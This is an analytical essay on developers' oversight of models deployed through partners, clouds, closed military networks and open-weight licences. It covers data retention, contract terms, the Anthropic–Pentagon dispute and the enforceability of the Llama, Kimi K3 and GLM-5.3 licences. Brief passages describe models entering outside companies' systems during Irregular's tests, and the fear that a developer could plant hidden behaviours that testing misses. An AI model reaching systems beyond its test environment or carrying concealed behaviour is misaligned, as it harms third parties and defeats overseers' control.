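A developer can't give a partner orders as it could a subsidiary, so its power depends on the contract and on who runs the model. A developer that runs the model itself can stop answering the partner's requests, but if the partner has a copy of the weights, the developer has to rely on the partner to act.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a partner resells the developer's own service, as Amazon does with Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic tells those customers that data retention works the same way as on its own API. Companies that embed a model in their products often buy access to the developer's service too. When a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, the assistant's maker adds instructions and files and sends the request to the model's developer. Both companies can see the request, though the developer may not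 know which programmer made it.

A cloud company can instead run the model on its own machines. Amazon Bedrock keeps models in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and AWS states that the models' developers have no access to those accounts. The developer has given AWS a copy of its weights and trusts AWS to guard them.

Some customers want to run the model on their own closed premises, perhaps on a network with no internet connection. Google offers Gemini for such networks through Google Distributed Cloud. The developer can't see the prompts on a disconnected network, but it may still be able to protect the weights. Some processors can keep a model encrypted while they run it, so the customer's staff can use the model but can't easily copy it.

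Outside testers are a different kind of partner. A firm testing a model for dangerous abilities might build an imitation corporate network and connect the model to it. The developer usually keeps the weights, while the tester writes the prompts and decides what the model can access.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Partner resells or embeds the developer's service | Developer | Developer, and often the partner |
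| Cloud company hosts the model | Cloud company | Cloud company, and the developer only if they arrange it |
| Customer runs the model on closed premises | Customer or its contractor | Customer |
| Outside firm tests the model | Usually the developer | Tester, and usually the developer |

It's hard to tell from a product's name which arrangement applies. Microsoft Foundry sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models itself and states that customers' prompts are not available to OpenAI, but it describes Anthropic as the company that runs Claude and processes the data. This is true even of the "Hosted on Azure" option, which Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes as a service that Anthropic operates on Microsoft's infrastructure. A customer who switches from a GPT model to a Claude model in the same catalogue therefore also changes who handles its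 data.

### Claude Fable 5 on three clouds

By default, Anthropic applies its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 on every platform, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft carry it out differently.

When Claude Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, customers could not use it without sharing their data with Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Businesses objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models, that Microsoft had restricted their internal use, and that Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement within three months.

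Anthropic relaxed the 30-day data retention requirement for Bedrock customers who qualify for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. They can use Fable 5 with no retention until 31 December 2026. After that, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the requirement will apply to them too, though AWS plans to let them hold the encryption keys and store the data themselves.

By October 2026, AWS had stopped sharing Bedrock customers' content with model developers, as AWS's *Data retention* explains. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access to Fable 5, but AWS employees now carry it out. Customers must change a setting to allow this review, or Bedrock blocks their requests. One AWS page limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but another allows review of any request.

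Google's arrangement gives Anthropic more information. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains that Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and that both Google and the developer run automated tools on the logs. Customers must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5. Google employees may read flagged prompts and ask the customer about them. If abuse is severe or continues, Google can suspend or end the customer's access.

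On Foundry, Microsoft handles billing and customer login, but Anthropic runs the model. Anthropic offers only some of its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Microsoft's infrastructure, so Fable 5 runs on Anthropic's own.

| Fable 5 | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the logs | AWS | Google, which shares data with Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who screens for abuse | AWS | Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
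| What Anthropic receives | No prompts or outputs | Prompts and outputs | Prompts and outputs, because it runs the model |
| Who can suspend a customer | AWS | Google | Anthropic, by refusing requests, and Microsoft, through the customer's account |

The last entry for Foundry is inferred from who runs each part of the service. AWS and Google explicitly describe their own powers of suspension. AWS's power is broad enough that it may suspend a customer for not replying to an email asking how they are using Bedrock.

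Anthropic still decides which customers may use Claude on Bedrock without data retention, and Microsoft says Anthropic has sole discretion over who gets Mythos 5 on Foundry. But Anthropic has given up the ability to see what ordinary customers do with Fable 5 on Bedrock. AWS doesn't specify whether it tells Anthropic when it suspends someone for misusing Claude, though it could report suspensions without sharing any prompts.

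Without that view, Anthropic is less able to catch patterns of misuse, which was the retention rule's original purpose, though its customers have more privacy from it. Someone planning an attack could send half of the requests through Bedrock and half through Google Cloud. AWS would see only the first half, Google and Anthropic would see only the second, and each half might look harmless on its own. In June, Anthropic could have compared the two.

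### Flow-down terms, audits and termination

A developer that wants its partner's customers to follow its rules can contract with them directly. Google's customers, for example, use Claude under Anthropic's commercial terms. The developer can instead require the partner to include certain conditions, called flow-down terms, in its contracts with customers.

The data company Databricks offers its customers the Kimi models of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI under extra terms. Customers may not use the models or their outputs to build or improve anything that competes with Kimi. They also may not remove Moonshot's notices and attributions, or authorise anyone else to do any of these things.

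Moonshot's contract with Databricks isn't public, so it isn't certain that Moonshot demanded these terms. But the ban on competing with Kimi protects Moonshot's business much more than Databricks', which suggests that Moonshot did. People who download Kimi's weights get a separate licence with its own conditions.

Suppose an insurer uses Kimi on Databricks and secretly trains a rival model on the answers. Databricks could sue the insurer for breach of contract, but Moonshot ordinarily couldn't. A contract normally gives rights only to its parties, unless they clearly meant to benefit someone else. Moonshot would have to press Databricks to act, and its leverage would depend on what Databricks had promised. With more resellers in between, Moonshot might not even know the insurer's name.

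Someone also has to discover the breach. An audit right lets one party inspect another's records, or send an accountant or engineer to do so. Software companies have long used audits to check that customers aren't running more copies than they paid for. An auditor checking for a forbidden use of Kimi's answers would need to see the insurer's training data, because the finished model's weights don't include a list of the data used to train it. The Kimi terms contain no audit right, though the customer's main agreement with Databricks could include one. Without one, Databricks would have to rely on its own logs and tips from outsiders.

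Databricks may suspend or terminate access immediately if it reasonably suspects a violation, and the Kimi terms don't require it to warn the customer or allow time to fix the problem. Suspension stops access but, unlike termination, leaves the contract in force. Contracts commonly allow termination for a serious breach, and some also allow it after a notice period or when a partner changes owner.

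A customer that holds the weights has to delete them after termination, and the developer's best evidence of deletion may be a signed certificate.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. It also has its own model, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor.

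OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, so OpenAI didn't have to show that Cursor had done anything wrong. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, which put the shutoff on 12 November, and decided to supply no new models in the meantime. It praised Cursor's team but said it couldn't trust the new owner. By its account, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

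Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be neutral infrastructure, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the withdrawal as a competitive move that would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI could have had both motives, since a developer that sells models to a competitor has a commercial reason to cut it off and also a reason to worry that the competitor will train on its outputs.

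The cutoff would have been partial in any case. It would have ended Cursor's role as a reseller of OpenAI's models, but IBTimes Australia reports that programmers could have kept using them in Cursor with their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Many Cursor users could therefore still have sent the same requests from software that SpaceX owned.

OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that gave Grok Build the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX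 can use the models and their outputs.

OpenAI may have used the threat of termination to get better terms. It hasn't disclosed the protections, so outsiders can't tell whether they would stop the conduct it complained about in August. Clubic also relays less flattering guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI chose to stay even though it had a clear contractual right to leave and technical control of its own service. A right to terminate gives a developer less control over a partner if losing that partner would hurt the developer too.

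### Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems

In its dispute with the US Department of Defense, Anthropic had to explain in court what it could do to a model on a closed network run by someone else. Claude had reached the military's classified systems through Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and the company refused to drop either restriction. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use.

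The negotiations failed. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which can keep a company's products out of military contracts. In March Anthropic sued in a federal court in California and the federal appeals court in Washington.

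In a sworn declaration that month, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, said the company couldn't see what military users typed. He said it had no back door or remote switch to disable Claude, and that its employees couldn't log in to change the model during an operation. Anthropic could prepare an updated version, but the government and its cloud provider would have to approve and install it before the military could use it.

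Ramasamy was defending his employer, but his account fits how a disconnected network works. If it is right, Anthropic could no longer observe, correct or withdraw the copies already in use. It could still refuse to supply a new version or to renew a contract. Claude might also refuse some requests because the effects of its training are in the weights and don't depend on a connection to Anthropic.

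The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might still disable the model, or alter its behaviour in advance, if the company decided that the military had crossed one of its lines. Ramasamy's declaration is a much better answer to the worry about disabling the model than to the worry about altering it. Anthropic trains the model before delivery, and the military can't be sure that testing an update will reveal every hidden behaviour. The same is true of any developer whose model the military uses, including developers that accept all lawful uses. The government therefore needed a reason to think that Anthropic was especially likely to sabotage its own product, and its main evidence was the contract dispute.

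The two sides also disagreed about the restrictions. The Pentagon said that the law and its own policies already governed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that elected officials and commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. It didn't want to negotiate exceptions with a company in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered data into a picture of someone's life. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, denied in her own declaration that Anthropic had ever asked for a role in approving military operations.

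On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that the designation was probably unlawful and that the government appeared to be retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. On 8 April the Washington appeals court declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during an active conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses. It also asked the parties to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

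Anthropic's lack of access helped its defence against the charge of sabotage but weakened the restrictions that had started the dispute. If the company couldn't see the prompts, it couldn't check whether an analyst was using Claude for mass surveillance. It would have had to rely on the department's assurances, the model's refusals and perhaps a leak. The restrictions could still have mattered, because officials may follow a contract even when nobody outside can check, and an employee who objects can cite a written ban.

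### Gemini on Apple's servers

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini. They said in a joint statement that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. The agreement is therefore mainly a case of a licensee running a model on its own infrastructure, although the model serves consumers rather than staff on a closed site.

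Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that it keeps no user data after answering a request and even Apple's engineers can't read what people ask. If the Gemini-based models run there as Apple describes, Google can't monitor their use, and Apple can't keep a log for Google to inspect. Google can improve later versions of Gemini, but Apple decides when to adopt them and what safeguards to put around them.

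The agreement may give Apple even more independence than this. In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and could use the model's answers to train smaller ones for its devices. By contrast, Databricks' customers aren't allowed to use Kimi to train a competitor. Since Apple's contract with Google is secret, it isn't clear whether Apple could keep the smaller models if the agreement ended.

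The joint statement also mentioned Google's cloud technology, and Bloomberg reported in January that the companies were discussing whether to run a later version of Siri on Google's servers. That would be a different arrangement, because Google would hold the weights. Whether Google could also read the Siri requests handled there would depend on how the companies built the system.

### Tests run by Irregular

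In 2026, Meta and Google models entered the systems of outside companies during tests run by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for AI developers. Most contracts between developers and partners cover how customers use a model, but the people affected here weren't customers of anyone involved and hadn't agreed to anything.

In a test like this, the tester normally builds the environment, so it is in the best position to check that the model can't reach real systems. The developer can't do that by changing its acceptable use policy. But it chooses the tester and decides whether to supply a version with fewer safeguards, which testers often need to measure what a model can do. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can also watch the requests and stop answering them.

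Although Irregular was the tester, how much of the responsibility was Meta's or Google's therefore depends on who approved the network's configuration, who was monitoring the test and how quickly they could stop it. A developer could reasonably insist on checking the network before the test starts and on having someone from each company on duty who can end it.

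## Licences attached to open weights

Unlike a partner, someone who downloads open weights often signs no contract with the developer. The developer's legal control over that person comes from the licence published with the files. Courts haven't settled several points of copyright and contract law that determine whether a strict licence lets a developer control what other people do with forks.

### What the licences permit and forbid

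The simplest licences for models were written for software. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-120b, also licenses the developer's patents and requires people who redistribute the files to mark the ones they changed. Neither restricts what people use the model for, and both let a company fine-tune the model, keep the new weights secret and sell access to them.

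Both licences were written for program code, but a model release also includes weights, documentation and sometimes data. The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW to cover all of these in one licence. Version 1.1 came out in May 2026 and grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Its only affirmative condition is that people who distribute the model keep the notices, the foundation's Michael Dolan explains in *For Approval* (2026), a message to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences.

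OpenMDW 1.1 also ends a user's permission if they sue claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to someone else's suit. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer taking part in the review, objected that this would punish a programmer whose code the developer had deliberately copied. Dolan replied that the programmer could still sue and win, and would be unlikely to want to keep using a model they were calling unlawful. The clause protects the developer against lawsuits but does not address misuse of the model.

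Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, add a list of forbidden uses. BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM, published one in 2022. It forbids using BLOOM to give medical advice or to predict whether someone will commit a crime, among other things. Anyone who distributes a fork must impose the same restrictions on its recipients, a requirement known as a flow-down term. The RAIL for the image generator Stable Diffusion also reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developers had no technical means of doing that on other people's computers.

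Some companies write their own licences, and Meta's for its Llama models is the best known. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs Meta's permission to use it, which affects only a few of the largest technology firms. A use policy forbids military work, among other things. Early versions of the licence also banned people from using Llama to train competing models. Since Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama", though TechTarget describes the licence as banning it.

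| Licence | Limits on use | Duties when distributing a fork |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Keep the notice |
| Apache 2.0 | None, though suing over patents ends the patent licence | Keep the notices, include the licence, mark changed files |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | None, though suing over patents or copyright ends the whole licence | Keep the notices |
| BLOOM's RAIL | A list of forbidden uses | Include the licence and impose the same list on recipients |
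| Llama (since 3.1) | A use policy, and Meta's permission for the largest companies | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama", start the fork's name with "Llama" |

In 2026 Meta and Google both switched to Apache 2.0 for their open models, while leading Chinese developers became more restrictive, as Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. Dolan points out that models already released keep the licence text they shipped with, so the old Llama models still carry Meta's terms, and Chinese models released under the MIT licence are still free of restrictions.

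### Licences on the 500 most-downloaded models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found an explicit licence for 425 models (85.0%) but an acceptable use policy for only 106 (21.2%). Apache 2.0 was the most common licence, with 223 models, and MIT had 63. Together, permissive licences covered 61.4% of the sample.

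The share of models with a use policy depends on what counts as having one. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the licences nor the model cards (the descriptions on the download pages) mention it. A user could therefore read everything that came with a Qwen download without learning that the policy existed. Counting the policy would nearly double the share, to about 40%.

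The other 75 models had no explicit licence. If copyright covers their weights, then strictly speaking nobody has clear permission to copy them. If it doesn't, nobody needs permission, and the licences on the other 425 models can't rely on copyright in the weights.

### The argument that a licence controls forks

For a licence to give a developer control over a fork, four things have to be true:

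1. The developer owns a right over the weights that it can license.
2. The licence binds the person running the fork.
3. The developer can find out when that person breaks the terms.
4. A remedy is available and worth pursuing.

If any of these premises is false, the developer can't count on stopping someone who refuses to cooperate, though the licence may still influence people who want to follow the rules. Finding a breach is largely a technical problem of tracing forks, while the other three premises depend mainly on the law.

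### Whether the developer owns the weights

Most of these licences are essentially copyright licences. The law forbids people to copy a protected work without permission, and the licence gives that permission on certain conditions. ScanCode LicenseDB's *GLM-130B License* reproduces an older Z.AI licence, which grants a "copyright license" to the model's parameters (its weights) for non-commercial research only. If the law doesn't forbid copying weights, people don't need a copyright licence to copy them and can ignore its conditions.

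American copyright requires a human author, and Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that weights probably don't have one. People choose the training data, model design and settings, but an algorithm then picks billions of numbers that no person wrote or could have predicted. Dolan likewise told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable works. He isn't neutral, because his foundation promotes a licence meant to solve this problem, but Henderson and Lemley reach a similar view without that interest.

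A developer could reply that its engineers' choices shape the weights, just as a photographer's choices shape a photograph. This comparison is weakened by the fact that a photographer can see roughly what the picture will show, while engineers can't foresee the weights in the same way. The developer also can't rely on the cost of training, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about telephone directories, that hard work alone doesn't create copyright.

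Courts have ruled on the separate question of whether weights contain other people's works. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Neither court had to decide whether the developer owned copyright in the weights, and Chae and colleagues find no settled precedent on that question.

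Other rights don't fill the gap very well. Weights stop being a trade secret once the developer publishes them. A patent could cover a method of training or running the model, but only if the developer has one. EU law protects investment in collecting existing data into a database, but the Court of Justice has excluded investment in creating new data, which is closer to what training does.

Copyright very probably covers the program code that comes with many models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the download page for the company's largest model, includes a licence that covers both code and weights. But a company could replace Moonshot's code with its own or with independent software such as vLLM, for which the same page gives instructions.

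### Whether the licence binds the person running the fork

If copyright covers the weights, a licence can bind people who never agreed to it. Anyone who copies them without meeting the licence's conditions has no permission and is infringing. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court applied this reasoning to free software for controlling model trains. A company had copied the software without the credits its licence required. The court held that these requirements were conditions, so the programmer could sue for copyright infringement.

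Some licence terms, however, are promises rather than conditions, and breaking a promise is a breach of contract, not copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically, another appeals court held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Blizzard's ban on such software was only a promise. Under this test, a duty to include a notice with every copy of a fork looks like a condition. A ban on using the fork for espionage looks more like Blizzard's ban, so copyright may be least useful for enforcing the terms that matter most for safety.

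A contract binds only those who have agreed to it. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without asking users to accept them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), for example, a court refused to hold a customer to terms behind a link at the bottom of the page. Meta is in a stronger position with Llama because it asks people to accept the licence before they download the model, and the licence also treats using the model as acceptance.

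A licence may not bind people who get the model from someone else. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced the terms that came in the box with a telephone directory on CD, even though copyright didn't cover the listings. But the court also observed that the licence wouldn't affect someone who found a copy on the street. Someone who downloads a fork of a Meta model from a stranger's page is in much the same position, especially if the stranger has removed the licence. The new user never agreed to Meta's terms, although the stranger may have broken them by removing the licence.

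Even an explicit promise may be unenforceable in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2022 an appeals court threw out a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics Genius didn't own. Henderson and Lemley think that many restrictions on AI models could fail for this reason. The *ProCD* court took the opposite view of a similar contract, so the result may depend on where the developer sues. No reported decision seems to have settled any of these points for a licence on model weights.

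### A use policy beside an Apache licence

Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, but its separate usage policy forbids some uses that the licence allows. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence leaves no room for such a policy. Section 2 gives everyone broad rights to use and copy the work, and the conditions in section 4 apply only to redistribution. Someone who ignores the usage policy can therefore still comply fully with the licence.

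They also cite section 9 of Apache 2.0 as showing that users don't have to accept the licence. This seems to be a mistake, because that section is about redistributors who offer their own warranties. It is section 9 of version 3 of the GPL that covers acceptance. Their main argument doesn't depend on this point, since the conflict comes from what section 2 of Apache 2.0 permits.

A developer could make everyone accept the use policy before downloading the model. Accepting it would create a promise alongside the licence, which a court might enforce against the person who made it. But that person could republish the model under Apache 2.0, and anyone who took the new copy would get the developer's permission without having promised anything. Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models and attaching the use policy as part of the licence. That would remove the contradiction between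 the licence and the policy, but it wouldn't settle whether the developer owns the weights.

Redistributors can add terms too. NVIDIA, for example, distributes a smaller Z.AI model under its own agreement and lists the original MIT licence as additional information (NVIDIA, *GLM-5.3 Flash*). Dolan argues that adding a second licence can't take away permission that the original owner already gave to everyone. By his reasoning, someone who dislikes NVIDIA's terms can rely on the MIT licence for Z.AI's work.

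### Whether a remedy is worth pursuing

A developer has fairly strong remedies for copyright infringement, but only if it owns the copyright. A court can order an infringer to stop, and American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement if the owner registered the work in time. The owner can also send a notice asking a website such as Hugging Face to take the files down, which costs almost nothing.

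In a contract case, a court usually awards the money that the breach cost the other side. A developer that gives its model away will struggle to show that it lost anything when someone used the model to write spam. A developer that charges for commercial use can show its loss much more easily by pointing to the unpaid fee. Terms that protect revenue are therefore easier to enforce through damages than terms that protect the public.

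A lawsuit could also backfire. If a court ruled that weights have no copyright, the developer would lose much of its control over everyone who used its models, and so would other developers. A developer may benefit more from leaving its copyright claim untested, as long as people respect it, than from suing one small company.

### Llama and Chinese military research

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool, by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to answer military questions. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Meta's policy banned military uses and espionage, and the company said any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

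Nothing suggests that this reply had any effect on ChatBIT. Meta could have tried to sue, but it would have had to show that it owned the weights or that the researchers had agreed to its terms. It would then have had to persuade a Chinese court to act against the Chinese army. Meta also couldn't withdraw the researchers' copy of the weights. The public learned of the project only because the researchers had described it in a paper.

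The ChatBIT case is an extreme test because a foreign army is very hard to sue. It also doesn't show that Llama gave the army anything important. The researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, which is very little for a language model, and Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do. But a military ban most needs to stop people who want a model for weapons or spying, and many of them will be beyond the reach of an American court.

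Days after the report, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. Meta's permission mattered to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which have lawyers and government customers who would object to an unlicensed model. The ban had therefore restricted the American defence industry more than the army that had apparently ignored it.

### Why large companies comply

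A large company will often follow a licence even if a court might not enforce it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's advice to companies considering open-weight models, treats the licence as the first issue to address, ahead of copyright and regulation. It advises them to check before deployment that the licence permits their planned use, and to look into the licensing history of any modified model obtained through an intermediary. A company that follows this advice may reject a fork because of its licence or licensing history, even if nobody has threatened to sue.

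Customers add to the pressure, because a bank buying software may ask its supplier to promise that it has the right to use everything in the product. The supplier can't safely make that promise just because weights probably have no copyright. Negotiating a licence or choosing another model usually costs less than going to court to settle the question.

A cautious legal department may also go further than the developer intended and turn down a model that the company was free to use. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that the elaborate use restrictions in company licences are unfamiliar and hard to interpret. A small group with no lawyers, customers or fixed address has less reason to comply. Licences therefore work best on established businesses, and the newest ones focus on businesses that host models for others.

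### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. It had released the earlier Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with an added paragraph requiring large commercial products to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The K3 licence keeps this requirement for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and adds a rule for hosts.

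The new rule applies to companies that offer "Model as a Service". The licence defines this as giving others access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products that build the model into specific features, and services that only pass requests to a model that someone else hosts. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or its forks for any commercial purpose.

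The $20 million can come from any source, including products unrelated to AI. Webster and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the threshold "comically low" and think almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it. The rule also covers more than hosting. Suppose a retailer with large sales owns a small company that rents out models. The retailer would need Moonshot's agreement before putting a downloaded copy of K3 into its shopping app, although the app alone wouldn't count as Model as a Service.

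One exemption covers using K3 through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners. The other covers internal use, where nobody outside the organisation gets the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities. A cloud company could use K3 to sort its own files, but it might lose the exemption if it sent K3's summaries to clients.

The licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't list any forbidden uses. It also doesn't ban people who download K3 from training a competing model, whereas Databricks' customers agree to such a ban when they use Kimi models there.

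K3's licence gives permission subject to conditions but, unlike Llama's, doesn't state that people accept it by clicking or by using the model. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, a host that has signed nothing could argue that it needs no permission and has made no promise. Moonshot could reply that the host accepted the terms by its conduct, but its licence supports that argument less well than Meta's would. Hosts may still prefer to sign, and Webster and Xu write that Moonshot is already getting commercial agreements from American companies.

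### The GLM-5.3 licence

Z.AI added a narrower rule to the licence for GLM-5.3, whose weights it had held back for security testing. The licence otherwise follows the MIT text almost word for word, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, and defines Model as a Service the same way as K3's. A company that provides Model as a Service must pass Z.AI's security review before any commercial use if "the aggregate revenue of the Licensee and its affiliates" exceeds $10 billion over 12 consecutive months, in the wording Brand and Lambert quote.

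Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out computing power, wrongly describes the rule as covering any Model as a Service business that itself makes more than $10 billion. The licence also counts affiliates' revenue, and both noze and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, say so. A supermarket group with $30 billion in sales and a hosting subsidiary that makes $50 million would therefore have to pass the review under the licence, but not under Spheron's description.

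Brand and Lambert point out that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", whereas its Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law does define, so the two versions might not cover the same companies. The licence lets Z.AI "reasonably" determine the scope and method of the review. Because of that word, which noze's summary omits, a rejected host could argue that the scope or method was unreasonable, but it would still have to let a competitor inspect its security or go without the model.

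The rule seems oddly targeted for a safety measure. It applies to the largest cloud companies, which generally have the most staff to detect misuse, but not to a small host that keeps no records. Z.AI may have reasoned that the largest hosts reach the most people, or it may have wanted some control over its biggest potential competitors. An ordinary company can treat the licence as if it were MIT. Z.AI also offers the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, and by 2 September that model had more than four times as many downloads as the larger one, according to noze's figures.

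### Why the size of K3 gives Moonshot leverage

Moonshot's rule for hosts matters because so few people can run K3 themselves. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors has 1.128 terabytes of GPU memory, so K3 needs at least two such servers. At the price Spheron listed on 27 November 2026, two servers would cost about $78 an hour, or about $57,000 for a month of continuous use. At Moonshot's launch price of $15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), the same money would buy nearly 4 billion tokens.

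Most customers will find it cheaper to pay a host than to run their own copy of the model, though a firm with heavy use or very sensitive data may want its own. A host with more than $20 million in revenue needs Moonshot's agreement, so Moonshot can ask for a share of what these customers pay. The hosts advertise the model publicly, so Moonshot doesn't have to find millions of individual users.

The developer of GLM-5.3 has less leverage of this kind. The model has about 753 billion parameters, and Cornelißen estimates that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a compressed version. Compression makes the answers somewhat worse, but it lets a small firm run the model without a host.

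Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting K3 and wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to an August 2026 Reuters report relayed by Outlook Business. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed on the revenue split, access to data or how to audit token sales. An audit would matter to Moonshot because only the host knows how much it has sold when it runs the model on its own machines. Moonshot had reportedly made similar deals with smaller cloud platforms.

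Large cloud providers also have leverage over Moonshot. Companies mostly buy models through them, and Moonshot doesn't have enough computers to serve everyone itself. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers when demand for K3 surged, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. A cloud provider that dislikes the price can offer a rival open-weight model instead, such as an earlier Chinese model under the MIT licence.

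The agreements also make Moonshot more vulnerable to American sanctions. A host that only downloaded a Chinese model had no dealings with its developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Webster and Xu, holds that courts might not let the government ban such downloads, since they could count as receiving information, which some trade restrictions exempt. But a contract to pay Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, and the government could stop it by putting the company on a sanctions list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist.

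## Whether a fork can be traced and its terms followed

Moonshot can find the companies that host Kimi K3 because they advertise it. Most forks are harder to find, since anyone who downloads a model can rename it, change it and build it into a product. A developer can look for forks by reading what people disclose about their models or by testing the models.

### Five kinds of derivative

A fine-tune starts from the developer's weights, and the extra training usually changes them very little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2, with its parent, using a measure on which identical weights score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Nous-Hermes scored 0.9998, so although it may answer differently from Llama 2, it is still Meta's model with small changes.

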